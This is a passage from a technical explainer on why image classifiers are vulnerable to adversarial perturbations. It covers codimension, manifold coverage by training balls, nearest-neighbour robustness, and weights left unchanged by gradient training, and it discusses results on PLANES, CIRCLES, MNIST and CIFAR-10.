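A weight of 0.1 on one flat direction tilts the boundary by less than 6° and shortens the distance to it by 0.5%. With 3,000 such weights, about as many as CIFAR-10 has normal directions, the distance shrinks by 82%. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary then moves the image by only 0.0032 along each flat direction and 0.032 along the useful direction. The useful direction is the only one that carries information about the class, and 0.032 is 3% of the way to the boundary along it.

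The two explanations fit together because codimension sets how many directions a boundary can tilt towards, and the small tilts add up. But the example assumes that the weights stay at 0.1 as n grows. If they shrank in proportion to 1/√n, the total tilt would stay the same, and extra flat directions would not make the classifier easier to fool with small L2 perturbations. Whether codimension makes a classifier less robust therefore depends on the classifier as well as the data.

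### Being right around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state the codimension argument for boundaries and class manifolds of any shape. An ideal boundary would follow the decision axis, which is the set of points equally far from their two nearest class manifolds. For two parallel sheets, the decision axis is the sheet halfway between them. For two concentric circles in a plane, with radii 1 and 3, it is the circle of radius 2.

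The reach is the shortest distance from the data manifold to the decision axis. It is 1 for the two circles and for two sheets that lie 2 apart.

Their attacker can move any point of a class manifold by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be right on the whole tubular neighbourhood of radius ε. If ε is smaller than the reach, the neighbourhoods of different classes don't overlap, and a boundary along the decision axis classifies all of them correctly. A robust and perfectly accurate classifier therefore always exists in this framework, and the difficulty is learning it from a finite sample. Tanay and Griffin's type 1 adversarial examples, where lower error requires a more fragile boundary, cannot arise here unless the classifier is too simple to follow the decision axis.

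The decision axis also depends on the norm. For two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in 500 dimensions, the L2 decision axis is the sphere halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. The L-infinity decision axis comes within an L2 distance of about 0.12 of the inner sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, so a boundary with the best possible L-infinity robustness can be fragile in L2. Other researchers had attributed the L2 weakness of a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network to overfitting. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell think the network instead learned the boundary that L-infinity training favours. The spheres have codimension one, so this effect comes from the ambient dimension.

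### How much of the neighbourhood the training balls cover

Adversarial training is meant to make a network classify every point correctly within a ball of radius ε around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ask what fraction of the data manifold's tubular neighbourhood those balls fill.

The volume of a ball of radius ε in d dimensions is V(d) × ε^d, where V(d) is the volume of a ball of radius 1. N training points therefore cover at most N × V(d) × ε^d, and less if their balls overlap. To get the volume of the neighbourhood, attach to every point of the manifold a ball that extends only in the d − k normal directions. If the manifold doesn't bend too sharply for the given ε, the neighbourhood has a volume of at least V(d − k) × ε^(d − k) × vol(M), where vol(M) is the k-dimensional size of the manifold (its length if k is 1, its area if k is 2). Dividing the first volume by the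 second gives

share covered ≤ [V(d) / V(d − k)] × N × ε^k / vol(M).

For a surface, k is 2 and V(d) / V(d − 2) is exactly 2π/d, so the bound is 2πNε² / (d × area). If the training set stays the same, the bound falls in proportion to 1/d.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built the PLANES dataset to study this case. It has two classes, each a 20 by 20 square. The squares lie 2 apart along one coordinate, and all the remaining coordinates are zero. The training set has 450 points, 225 on a regular grid on each square. With a total area of 800 and ε = 1, the bound is 2π × 450 / (800d), or about 3.5/d.

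| Ambient dimension | Share of the neighbourhood covered, at most | Median distance from the square, for points in the neighbourhood | How far sideways a ball reaches at that distance | Balls needed to fill the neighbourhood, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.917 | 0.40 | 1,270 |
| 100 | 3.5% | 0.993 | 0.12 | 12,700 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.9986 | 0.05 | 63,700 |

The same 450 balls cover both squares completely in each of these spaces. A classifier that is correct throughout the balls therefore has perfect accuracy on the data, but in 500 dimensions the balls cover less than 1% of the neighbourhood.

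The middle columns of the table show why. In an m-dimensional ball of radius 1, the share of the volume within a distance r of the centre is r^m. With 8 normal directions, 43% of the neighbourhood lies within 0.9 of the square. With 98, only about 0.003% does, and nearly all the rest is almost 1 away. At a distance h from the square, a ball of radius 1 centred on a grid point covers only the points within √(1 − h²) of the spot directly above its centre. This disc has a radius of 1 at the square itself, but only 0.05 at h = 0.9986. The grid points are √2 apart, so discs that small leave most of the space between them uncovered.

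With more intrinsic dimensions, the share drops much faster. Take a flat manifold with 26 dimensions in a space of 3,072, the top of the range of estimates for CIFAR-10, and suppose that we have enough training points on a regular grid for their balls to cover all of it. By the same bound, the balls would fill less than one part in 10^24 of the neighbourhood. (The real image manifold isn't flat and nobody knows its volume, so there is no corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 itself.)

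These numbers describe what an algorithm guarantees if it can assign any label outside the balls. A network trained on the 450 points doesn't assign labels at random there. Its decision boundary extends beyond the balls, and for PLANES a flat boundary halfway between the squares would be right everywhere. High coverage wouldn't make a classifier safe either, because an attacker looks for the worst point rather than a typical one. If a classifier were right on 99% of the neighbourhood, the remaining 1% could still pass close to every image.

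### What real networks do far from the data

Salvatore and colleagues started from images of random noise and changed each one in small steps until an ordinary trained CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spanned, using the participation ratio, which counts the directions that carry a substantial share of the variance. The images for each class spanned about 3,060 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class.

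They argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every image lies close to every class. In a simplified model, they replace the class region with an m-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random point to this ellipsoid is the sum of (3,072 − m)/6 and a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size, so each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds a sixth. As m rises from a few dimensions to all 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

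The measurement supports one part of the codimension argument, that networks give confident answers almost everywhere off the manifold. But the search started from noise images, which already vary in every direction. If small changes are enough to make any of them a "cat", the final images will span nearly all dimensions simply because the starting images did, so the result may partly reflect the networks' vulnerability to small changes. The model also greatly overestimates the size of the perturbation needed. Its squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while attacks on CIFAR-10 usually need only 0.5.

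Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found, as they had predicted, that those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and adversarial training could be responsible for both the lower dimension and the higher accuracy.

### How many samples a robust classifier needs

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem compares two ways of extending labels from the training points to the space around them. The first is a simplified model of adversarial training, an algorithm guaranteed to give the right label only within a radius equal to the reach around each training point. The second is the nearest neighbour classifier, which gives any input the label of the closest training point.

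Suppose that every point of the manifold has a training point of its own class within a distance δ, and let r be the reach. An input within ε of its class manifold is at most ε + δ from a training point of the right class. It is at least 2r − ε from any training point of the wrong class, because the straight line between them crosses the decision axis. The nearest neighbour classifier is therefore right whenever δ ≤ 2(r − ε). The ball-based algorithm needs the input to fall inside a ball, which requires δ ≤ r − ε, so nearest neighbours can handle gaps between training points that are twice as wide. If the training points lie up to τ away from the manifold, the nearest neighbour limit on δ falls by only τ.

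A factor of two in spacing makes a large difference in many dimensions, because covering a k-dimensional manifold takes a number of points proportional to (1/δ)^k. For k-dimensional versions of the two flat sheets in PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate that the ball-based algorithm requires 2^k / (1 + ε)^(k/2) times as many samples. With ε between 0 and 1, this ratio is at least 2^(k/2). For k = 2, it lies between 2 and 4. For k = 26, it is at least 8,192 and can approach 67 million.

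The exponent contains the intrinsic dimension k, and neither sample count depends on d. On PLANES, robustness to ε = 0.9 takes about 2,200 points with the ball-based algorithm and about 1,060 with nearest neighbours, whether the space has 3 dimensions or 3,000. The covered share in the table does collapse as d grows, but the table compares balls and a neighbourhood of the same radius. No finite training set on the squares can fill that neighbourhood, since at a distance of exactly 1 a ball reaches only the point directly above its centre. If the neighbourhood has even a slightly smaller radius than the balls, the number of points needed no longer depends on codimension.

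So the theorem shows that ball-based training is wasteful when the data have many intrinsic dimensions. The evidence that the problem gets worse as the codimension grows comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

### Circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested networks on data whose codimension they could vary without changing anything else. In their second dataset, CIRCLES, the two classes are concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points and 1,000 test points on each. The circles lie in the first two coordinates, and every additional coordinate is zero. In another dataset, PLANES, the test points are the centres of the grid cells, which are as far from the training points as any point on the squares can be.

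Each network had one hidden layer of 100 units, and the results are averages over 20 retrainings. Both attacks used the L2 norm. One took a single step along the gradient, like Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, and the other took 30 small steps.

On CIRCLES, the average robustness of ordinarily trained networks to both attacks fell steadily as the codimension grew. A different training algorithm gave the same trend with less variation between runs. In most cases the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circles.

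A lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. In two dimensions, a boundary made of straight segments needs at least 3 segments to separate the circles, at least 8 for a margin of 0.9 on both sides, and at least 23 for a margin of 0.99. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that their network is more than capable of representing a nearly perfect robust boundary. They also trained on CIRCLES with one extra coordinate and plotted slices of the boundary above and below the plane of the data. The networks had divided up this space too, although it contained no training points.

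They used adversarial training on PLANES, with an attacker that could move each training point by an L2 distance of up to 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded on test points, and the perturbation size needed to fool the classifier fell as the codimension grew. A nearest neighbour classifier using the same 450 training points made no errors at any perturbation size they tried.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, put numbers on the decline. They plotted accuracy under attack against perturbation size and took the average height of the curve, so that a score of 1 means no errors at any size. Adversarial training scored 0.94 at codimension 10 and 0.87 at codimension 500. (They also proposed replacing the balls with a different region around each training point.)

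Robustness falls with codimension here, but much less than coverage, the share of the neighbourhood inside the training balls. Between these two codimensions, coverage drops from at most 29% to at most 0.7%. A network that behaved arbitrarily outside the balls would have lost far more than 0.07 in robustness.

The layout of the test points is a further problem for the volume argument. With a grid spacing of √2, the centre of a cell is exactly 1 away from the four nearest training points. Each test point is therefore on the edge of four balls, and any step straight off the square, however small, takes it outside all of them. This is true at codimension 1 and at codimension 500, so loss of coverage can't be what makes the attacks easier as the codimension grows. The combined effect of many small tilts fits better, since each additional coordinate gives the network another weight that can bring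 the boundary nearer.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained on 1,682 and 6,498 points, which put every point of the squares within 0.5 and 0.25 of a training point, respectively. An algorithm that was correct in every ball of radius 1 around a training point would then resist perturbations of up to 0.87 and 0.97, in any codimension. Denser data improved actual adversarial training in low codimension but helped only slightly in high codimension. Again, at least some of the errors must lie inside the balls on which the network trained.

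Part of the reason may be that the attacker used in training missed many of those errors. On a two-coordinate version of PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that an adversarially trained network had almost no gradient near the data, so the training attacker took tiny steps and stopped short of the boundary. The network had adapted to that particular attacker, and attacks that used only the gradient's direction went further.

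Something similar happens with photographs. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, ran adversarial training on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. Even with the best settings for each pair, the networks withstood attacks of that size on only 75% of their own training images and 73% of test images. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's model of adversarial training, the training figure would be 100% and the test figure could be anything. Real networks do worse than the model inside the balls around training images, but probably much better outside them, since the drop on test images is so small.

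### Why nearest neighbours survive high codimension

On PLANES, the nearest neighbour classifier faces as many normal directions as the network. Suppose an attacker moves a test point by a vector u at right angles to both squares and to the line between them. By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared distance to every training point grows by the same amount, the squared length of u, so its nearest neighbour stays the same. At codimension 500, this holds for 499 of the 500 normal directions, and only movement along the remaining one, from one square towards the other, can change the predicted class.

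The PLANES layout also happens to favour nearest neighbours. Both squares have the same grid of samples, so the nearest sample to any point between them is on the nearer square, and the classifier's boundary runs exactly along the decision axis. If the samples on the opposite square were badly placed, 450 points would guarantee robustness only up to 0.75.

The test on CIRCLES was weaker because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ran the nearest neighbour classifier on adversarial examples generated for their networks. It classified essentially all of them correctly, but an input designed to cross one classifier's boundary need not cross another's, so this result alone is weak evidence of robustness. Their theorem supplies most of the missing evidence. With 1,000 random points on the larger circle, the widest space between neighbouring points is typically about 0.14, so every point on the circle is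 within about 0.07 of a sample. The classifier is then right for every perturbation of up to about 0.96, regardless of the attack or the codimension.

No such guarantee exists for MNIST, because nobody knows how densely 60,000 digits cover their manifolds. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell again started with transferred attacks. At an L-infinity size of 0.5, perturbations that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0% left the nearest neighbour classifier with 78% accuracy. They then designed an attack for nearest neighbours, which repeatedly moves a digit away from its neighbours in the true class and towards its neighbours in other classes. This attack fooled the nearest neighbour classifier but did not change the adversarially trained network's predictions.

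Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that many of these altered digits had begun to look like the other class. They say most people would see one of them as an 8, while the network was 91% confident it was a 0. On such images, the network is arguably the one making the mistake. This is a fair point about large perturbations, but it doesn't show how small a perturbation can fool nearest neighbours.

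In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed how to compute exactly the smallest perturbation that fools a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each training image of a wrong class, they find the shortest move that brings the input closer to that image than to any image of the right class. Finding each move is a standard optimisation problem with a single best solution, and the shortest of these moves is the smallest perturbation. Over 100 MNIST test digits, it averaged 1.49 in L2 norm. A simple earlier attack, which moves each digit straight towards the mean of another class, needed 4.56, so weak attacks can make this classifier look about three times as robust as it is.

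An average of 1.49 is not large. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small MNIST network with perturbations of about 1.8, but they were aiming for a chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Nearest neighbours do better in L-infinity. With perturbations of size 0.1, Wang and colleagues found an error rate of 27% for nearest neighbours and 82% for an ordinary convolutional network. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing, the gap almost disappeared (78% against 82%), and nearest neighbours got 23% of the unaltered pictures wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that a nearest-neighbour classifier could be more robust for some simple data, but they don't claim that it is a better model.

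Hagai and Weiss report that on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours beat adversarial training when the attack differs from the one used in training. They tested L2 perturbations of length up to 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 8/255. Averaged over the 45 pairs of classes, nearest neighbours kept 53% accuracy and the adversarially trained networks 28%. Under the L-infinity attack used in training, the networks did better, with 73% accuracy against 59% for nearest neighbours. The networks' much lower accuracy in L2 is what one would expect from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument about norms.

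But 53% is a poor score when there are only two classes. A program that answers "dog" to every picture gets 50% on dogs and frogs, and no attack can lower that. Hagai and Weiss's MNIST results are also hard to reconcile with the exact computation. They report that nearest neighbours kept 85% accuracy on pairs of digits at an L2 limit of 8.4, while Wang and colleagues found that a change of less than 2.5, on average, makes nearest neighbours confuse 8s and 0s. This casts some doubt on the CIFAR-10 figures too. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend nearest neighbours on raw pixels.

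Nearest-neighbour classifiers are therefore robust when the training points are dense, as they are for the circles and squares, but only moderately robust on real images, where the training points are sparse. If a digit's nearest neighbour of the right class is almost as far away as its nearest neighbour of a wrong class, a small perturbation is enough to make the wrong-class neighbour the closer one.

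The synthetic results show that high codimension alone does not produce adversarial examples, because a nearest neighbour classifier with the same training data in the same space has none at small perturbations. High codimension gives a classifier more directions in which it can make errors, but whether it makes them depends on the classifier. It is less clear how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from this. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found strong evidence that larger images are easier to attack, but could not determine whether the cause was high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves. On PLANES, the nearest neighbour classifier and the network differ because directions in which the data never vary cancel out when distances are compared, but affect the network's score unless its weights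 on them are zero.

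## Why does gradient training leave off-manifold directions unconstrained?

A network starts with random weights on every input direction, including those in which the data never vary. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss on the training inputs, but each step can change a first-layer weight vector only along directions that the training inputs span. If the data lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value.

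### Weights that never move

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) begins with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The paper splits each input into x, its coordinates along the data subspace, and y, its coordinates perpendicular to that subspace. The prediction is w_x · x + w_y · y. Every training input has y = 0, so w_y does not affect the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to w_y is zero. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient at each step, so w_y never changes.

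Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the second is always zero, and the right answer equals the first. If the weights start at 0.2 and 0.3, training moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0.3. The predictions on the data are perfect, but if an attacker changes the second coordinate by 1, the prediction moves by 0.3, although the right answer hasn't changed.

The gradient of a linear model's squared error on one example is the error multiplied by the input, so each training step adds a combination of training inputs to the weight vector. If the inputs all lie in a subspace, so does every step, whether or not the subspace lines up with the coordinate axes.

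Melamed and colleagues show that the same holds for a two-layer ReLU network. It has m hidden units, and its score is

N(x) = Σ u_i × max(w_i · x, 0),

where w_i is the weight vector of unit i and u_i is the weight of that unit's output. A unit is active on x if w_i · x is positive. The sign of the score gives the class, and the label is +1 or −1. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_i on a single example is zero if the unit is inactive. If the unit is active, the gradient is the slope of the loss times the label times u_i times x. This is again a number multiplied by the input. The loss function and the other units affect only the number, so the perpendicular part of every w_i stays where it started, however long training lasts. Melamed and colleagues assume that training changes only the first layer and that there is no weight decay.

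The derivation for the first layer also works in deeper fully connected networks, because the gradient there is still a number times the input. But the later layers change during training, and they determine how strongly the leftover weights affect the output. He and colleagues study deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU, so the whole network is equivalent to one weight vector w. The equation they use for how w changes during training implies that the perpendicular part of w keeps its direction but can change in length. It grows for as long as scaling up the whole network would lower the loss, so depth can amplify leftover weights.

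The Adam optimiser and convolutional networks, both common in practice, weaken the result. Adam rescales the step for each coordinate separately, so its steps are no longer combinations of training inputs, and weights can drift in perpendicular directions unless those directions coincide with single coordinates. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the image, so the gradient for a filter is a combination of image patches. A corner pixel that is black in every MNIST digit doesn't keep any filter weight fixed, because the same weight is also applied to the strokes in the middle.

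### How steep the score is off the data

Leftover weights matter only if they are large enough to change the score. Melamed and colleagues use a standard initialisation, which draws each first-layer weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the ambient dimension, so each weight vector starts with a length of about 1 for any d. The output weights are ±1/√m with random signs. Let ℓ be the codimension, so the data subspace has dimension d − ℓ.

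At an input on the subspace, the input gradient is the sum of u_i w_i over the active units. The normal gradient, its part perpendicular to the subspace, is the same sum with each w_i replaced by its leftover part. A leftover part has ℓ of the d random coordinates, so its squared length is about ℓ/d. Which units are active depends only on the trained parts of the weights, so the leftover parts in the sum are still independent random vectors. In high dimensions such vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the squared length of their sum is about the sum of their squared lengths. If the number of active units is a, the normal gradient's length is about √(aℓ/(md)).

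Melamed and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that the normal gradient has a length of at least √(aℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Suppose that CIFAR-10 images lie exactly in the subspace spanned by the 98 directions that hold 90% of their variance. Then ℓ is 2,974 and d is 3,072. If half the units are active (a/m = 0.5), the bound is √(0.5 × 0.968 / 2), or about 0.49, and the typical length is about 0.70. The chance of the length falling below the bound is less than 1 in 10^80.

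A network with a logistic loss of 0.05 on an image has a score of about 3, and at a slope of 0.70 the score would reach zero after an L2 distance of about 4.3. Many training programs first divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10, which shortens the distance to about 1.1 in the original units. Attacks on real CIFAR-10 networks usually need only 0.5. The comparison is rough because real networks are much deeper, but it suggests that leftover weights in a two-layer network account for only part of the vulnerability.

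The bound also depends on the fraction of directions that leave the subspace, ℓ/d, not on their number. For data with 98 dimensions, half the units active and a score of 3, the formulas give the following values. The two distances use the typical slope and assume that it stays constant and that the flat directions are single coordinates.

| Ambient dimension | Codimension | Lower bound on the normal gradient | L2 distance to the boundary | L-infinity distance |
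|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 98 | 0.35 | 6.0 | 0.76 |
| 980 | 882 | 0.47 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| 3,072 | 2,974 | 0.49 | 4.3 | 0.099 |
| 150,528 | 150,430 | 0.50 | 4.2 | 0.014 |

From the first row to the last, the codimension grows about 1,500-fold, while the L2 distance shrinks by less than a third. The total tilt levels off because the initial weights here shrink in proportion to 1/√d, whereas they were fixed at 0.1 in the earlier example. The L-infinity distance keeps shrinking, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. Melamed and colleagues also point out that an image's length grows with √d if its coordinates keep the same typical size, so even a constant L2 distance becomes small relative to that length.

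### One direction for many inputs

Since a steep slope alone doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial example, Melamed and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 constructs a perturbation and proves that it works.

Suppose that the input x0 lies on the subspace and has a positive score. Units with a positive output weight raise the score and units with a negative one lower it. Write ŵ_i for the leftover part of w_i. The perturbation is

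z = α × (sum of ŵ_i over the negative units − sum of ŵ_i over the positive units),

where α is a positive number that sets the length. Every ŵ_i is perpendicular to the data, so z is too.

Adding z to the input changes the value w_i · x of unit i by z · ŵ_i. The unit's own term in z contributes about αℓ/d to this change, upwards for negative units and downwards for positive ones. Accidental overlaps between ŵ_i and the other units' leftover parts contribute only about α√(ℓm)/d, so the unit's own term is larger when ℓ is much larger than m. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which ensures that with high probability every unit's value moves in the intended direction by at least αℓ/(4d).

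A ReLU unit's output never falls when its input rises, so the positive units can only contribute less and the negative ones can only contribute more, both of which lower the score. The proof counts only the negative units that were already active, since an inactive one might stay inactive. If there are a₋ of them, the score drops by at least a₋αℓ/(4d√m). Setting α to 8√m × d × N(x0) / (ℓa₋) makes this lower bound twice the original score, so the new score is at most −N(x0) and the class changes.

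The length of z is at most 8√2 × N(x0) × (m/a₋) × √(d/ℓ). For an input with a negative score, the attacker uses the opposite direction and counts the active positive units. The input x0 affects only the sign and length of z, so the attacker can use the same direction, or its opposite, for every input on the subspace.

This direction differs from the input gradient, which sums over only the active units. A step along the gradient could activate other units that push the score back up, and the proof would not bound their effect.

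For real image sizes, the condition is very restrictive. At the size of CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072), with ℓ = 2,974 and the natural logarithms used in the proof, eight hidden units need a codimension of at least 2,730, which is satisfied, but nine need 3,181, which exceeds ℓ. The theorem therefore covers networks with at most eight hidden units, and its probability of success for eight is at least 0.91. A network with 100 hidden units would need roughly 64,000 off-subspace directions.

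The guaranteed length is also far too long to count as a small perturbation. If two of the eight units are active and have the right sign, the bound is about 46 times the score. For a score of 1, that is a length of 46, while the largest possible distance between two valid CIFAR-10 images is 55.4. The bound is this large mostly because the proof is conservative. With terms of typical size and four of the eight units active, the score falls by about 0.49 per unit of length along z, so a perturbation about twice as long as the score should be enough to bring it to zero.

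Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a technical limitation of their proof, and their experiments support this. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. There is only one direction off the line, so the condition fails by a wide margin, but the decision boundary still passed close to the line between the points. The result was similar for a five-layer network, although training changed all its layers. These two-dimensional plots show that the effect persists when the theorem's assumptions fail, but they don't measure it in dimensions as high as those of images.

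### Leftover tilt and overfitted tilt

Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine had no weight on the 145 directions in which the digits never varied, and it tilted towards directions in which they varied a little. By contrast, weights left over from initialization are largest, relative to what training adds, in directions where the data don't vary at all.

He et al. analyse the case between these. They add noise of small size σ in a normal direction, unrelated to the target, so a single pair of weights minimises the loss. With N training examples, the noise and the target have a chance correlation of about 1/√N. Fitting this correlation takes a weight of about 1/(σ√N), because the weight multiplies a coordinate of size σ. (If the target is exactly linear in the data coordinate, that coordinate alone fits it, and the weight on the noise is zero.) The weight grows as σ shrinks unless N grows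 like 1/σ².

Gradient descent also takes longer to reach that weight in a narrow direction, with the time proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance. Together, the two estimates give the amount of weight that training adds in a limited time. The table assumes 10,000 examples, 10,000 steps of size 1, and a data coordinate with variance 1.

| Spread in the normal direction (σ) | Weight that minimises the loss | Share of the way there after 10,000 steps | Weight added by training |
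|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | none | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 |

Overfitting adds the most weight in directions where the data has an intermediate spread. Wider directions have enough variation to average out chance correlations, and in narrower ones training ends before the weight has moved far from its initial value.

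More training examples reduce the tilt caused by overfitting but do not change the weights left over from initialization in a flat direction. Smaller initial weights, an L2 penalty or added noise all reduce these leftover weights. The direction of the leftover tilt varies randomly between training runs, while the direction of the overfitted tilt depends on the training set.

### What remains after long training

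Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights matter only because training stops early. Under the logistic loss, the weights of a network that classifies its training set correctly grow without limit. Their direction approaches that of a maximum-margin solution, in which every weight vector is a combination of training inputs. The leftover part stays the same size, so its share of the total weight goes to zero. In the linear case, a leftover weight vector of length 1 tilts the boundary by 45° if the useful weight vector also has length 1, but by less than 6° if the useful one has length 10.

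That growth is extremely slow. The slope of the logistic loss is about 0.00005 at a score of 10, compared with 0.5 at zero, and Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops once the scores are moderately large. Haldar and colleagues accept that initial weights contribute to adversarial examples in practice, but don't think they are the main cause.

Another proposed source for the off-manifold part of the weights is the placement of the data clusters. In this model, each cluster is a low-dimensional flat patch, shifted within the larger space by its own random vector. After training has converged, the off-manifold part of every weight vector is a combination of these shifts and some noise. The network classifies typical new points correctly with high probability, but an attacker can fool it by moving the input along the sum of one class's shifts minus the sum of the other's.

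Haldar and colleagues bound the length of this perturbation in terms of the codimension, which they call the dimension gap. As the gap grows, the L2 bound falls and then levels off, while the L-infinity bound goes to zero. If the shifts are about as long as the cluster means, increasing the gap from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the L-infinity bound by a factor of about eight. Both are upper bounds on the size of the smallest perturbation that works, and they rest on strong assumptions, including that the cluster means are nearly at right angles to each other.

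In this model, too, the network's vulnerability doesn't come from the number of flat directions. Ten clusters have ten shifts, which span at most ten directions, and apart from noise the converged network has no weight on any other off-manifold direction. Each shift also identifies its cluster, so it carries information about the class. This is closer to Tanay and Griffin's tilting towards useful low-variance directions than to weights that training never changed.

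In the same paper, Haldar and colleagues also attacked networks trained on simulated clusters with 100 intrinsic dimensions, increasing the attack until accuracy fell to 10%. As the ambient dimension grew, the L2 size needed followed the predicted trend, and a growing part of each unrestricted perturbation lay off the manifold. Raising the intrinsic dimension inside a fixed space of 2,000 dimensions made the networks more robust. Smaller initial weights or weight decay helped slightly, but the off-manifold vulnerability stayed much the same, which supports their view that leftover weights are not the whole cause.

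They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises the ambient dimension (from 784 to 1,156 for a three-pixel border) without adding information. As the border widened, the L2 perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network shrank, then levelled off. Accuracy under L-infinity attacks also fell, and Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern. But a convolutional network applies the same filters to the border and the digit, so the border pixels feed into filters that training did change. The experiment therefore links padding to vulnerability but doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

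The last test used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Neighbour-based estimates of the intrinsic dimension stayed roughly constant, at about 21 to 23 by one method and 29 to 31 by another, while the number of coordinates rose from 12,288 to 307,200. The classifiers reached 99% accuracy, and those for larger images were easier to fool with L-infinity perturbations of up to 16/255. But the same L-infinity limit allows perturbations with five times the L2 length at 320 pixels as at 64, so we should expect some loss of robustness whatever the mechanism.

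### When narrow directions carry information

A direction can have low variance and still help to separate the classes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak separates the two classes perfectly and varies little within each class. The paper uses "off-manifold" to mean low-variance, so the beak is an off-manifold feature.

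The best classifier would use both features, but gradient descent learns the low-variance one slowly. Training steps must be small enough not to overshoot along the high-variance feature, and steps that small make little progress along the low-variance one. Haldar and colleagues prove, for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, that the number of steps needed in low-variance directions grows with the ratio of the high variance to the low variance. This ratio is about 500 for typical high-variance and low-variance directions of CIFAR-10.

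The training loss can be low before the network has learned much about the narrow feature. If a share ν of the examples lies where the classes overlap along the wide directions, training quickly lowers the loss to about 0.69ν and then almost stalls. With 1% overlap, the loss nearly stalls at about 0.007. The boundary then separates nearly all the data but lies closer to them than it needs to.

If this account is right, continuing ordinary training after accuracy stops improving should make networks more robust. Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for 4,000 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but accuracy under attack kept rising. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it rose faster with a second-order method, which adapts its step size to each direction. On CIFAR-10, the networks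 still classified about 60% of images correctly under L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, compared with 0% for ordinary networks in earlier work and 47% for an adversarially trained one.

There are good reasons to doubt these surprisingly high numbers. Haldar and colleagues measured robustness with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient of the loss. After thousands of epochs, the loss and its gradient are almost zero. Sometimes the gradient is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The attack Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used in training had the same problem on PLANES. Testing with an attack that works directly with the classifier's scores, or needs no gradient, would show how much of the gain is real.

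They found no gain from longer training in networks with batch normalisation, which they attribute to the different kind of margin such networks tend towards. This would fit the earlier finding by Galloway and colleagues that batch normalisation makes networks more fragile, but the rising curves for the other networks need to be confirmed first.

### Curved manifolds and real images

The frozen-weights argument holds only when the data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues pose the general case as an open problem, asking which manifolds, data distributions and networks allow a small adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the tangent space.

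High codimension alone does not leave weights unconstrained in off-manifold directions. The data must also lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension than the input space. For example, a curve in 100 coordinates built from sines and cosines of increasing frequency has codimension 99, but its points span all 100 dimensions. A direction normal to the curve at one point runs partly along the data somewhere else, so the training points there change the weights in that direction. Therefore, no part of any weight vector stays fixed during training.

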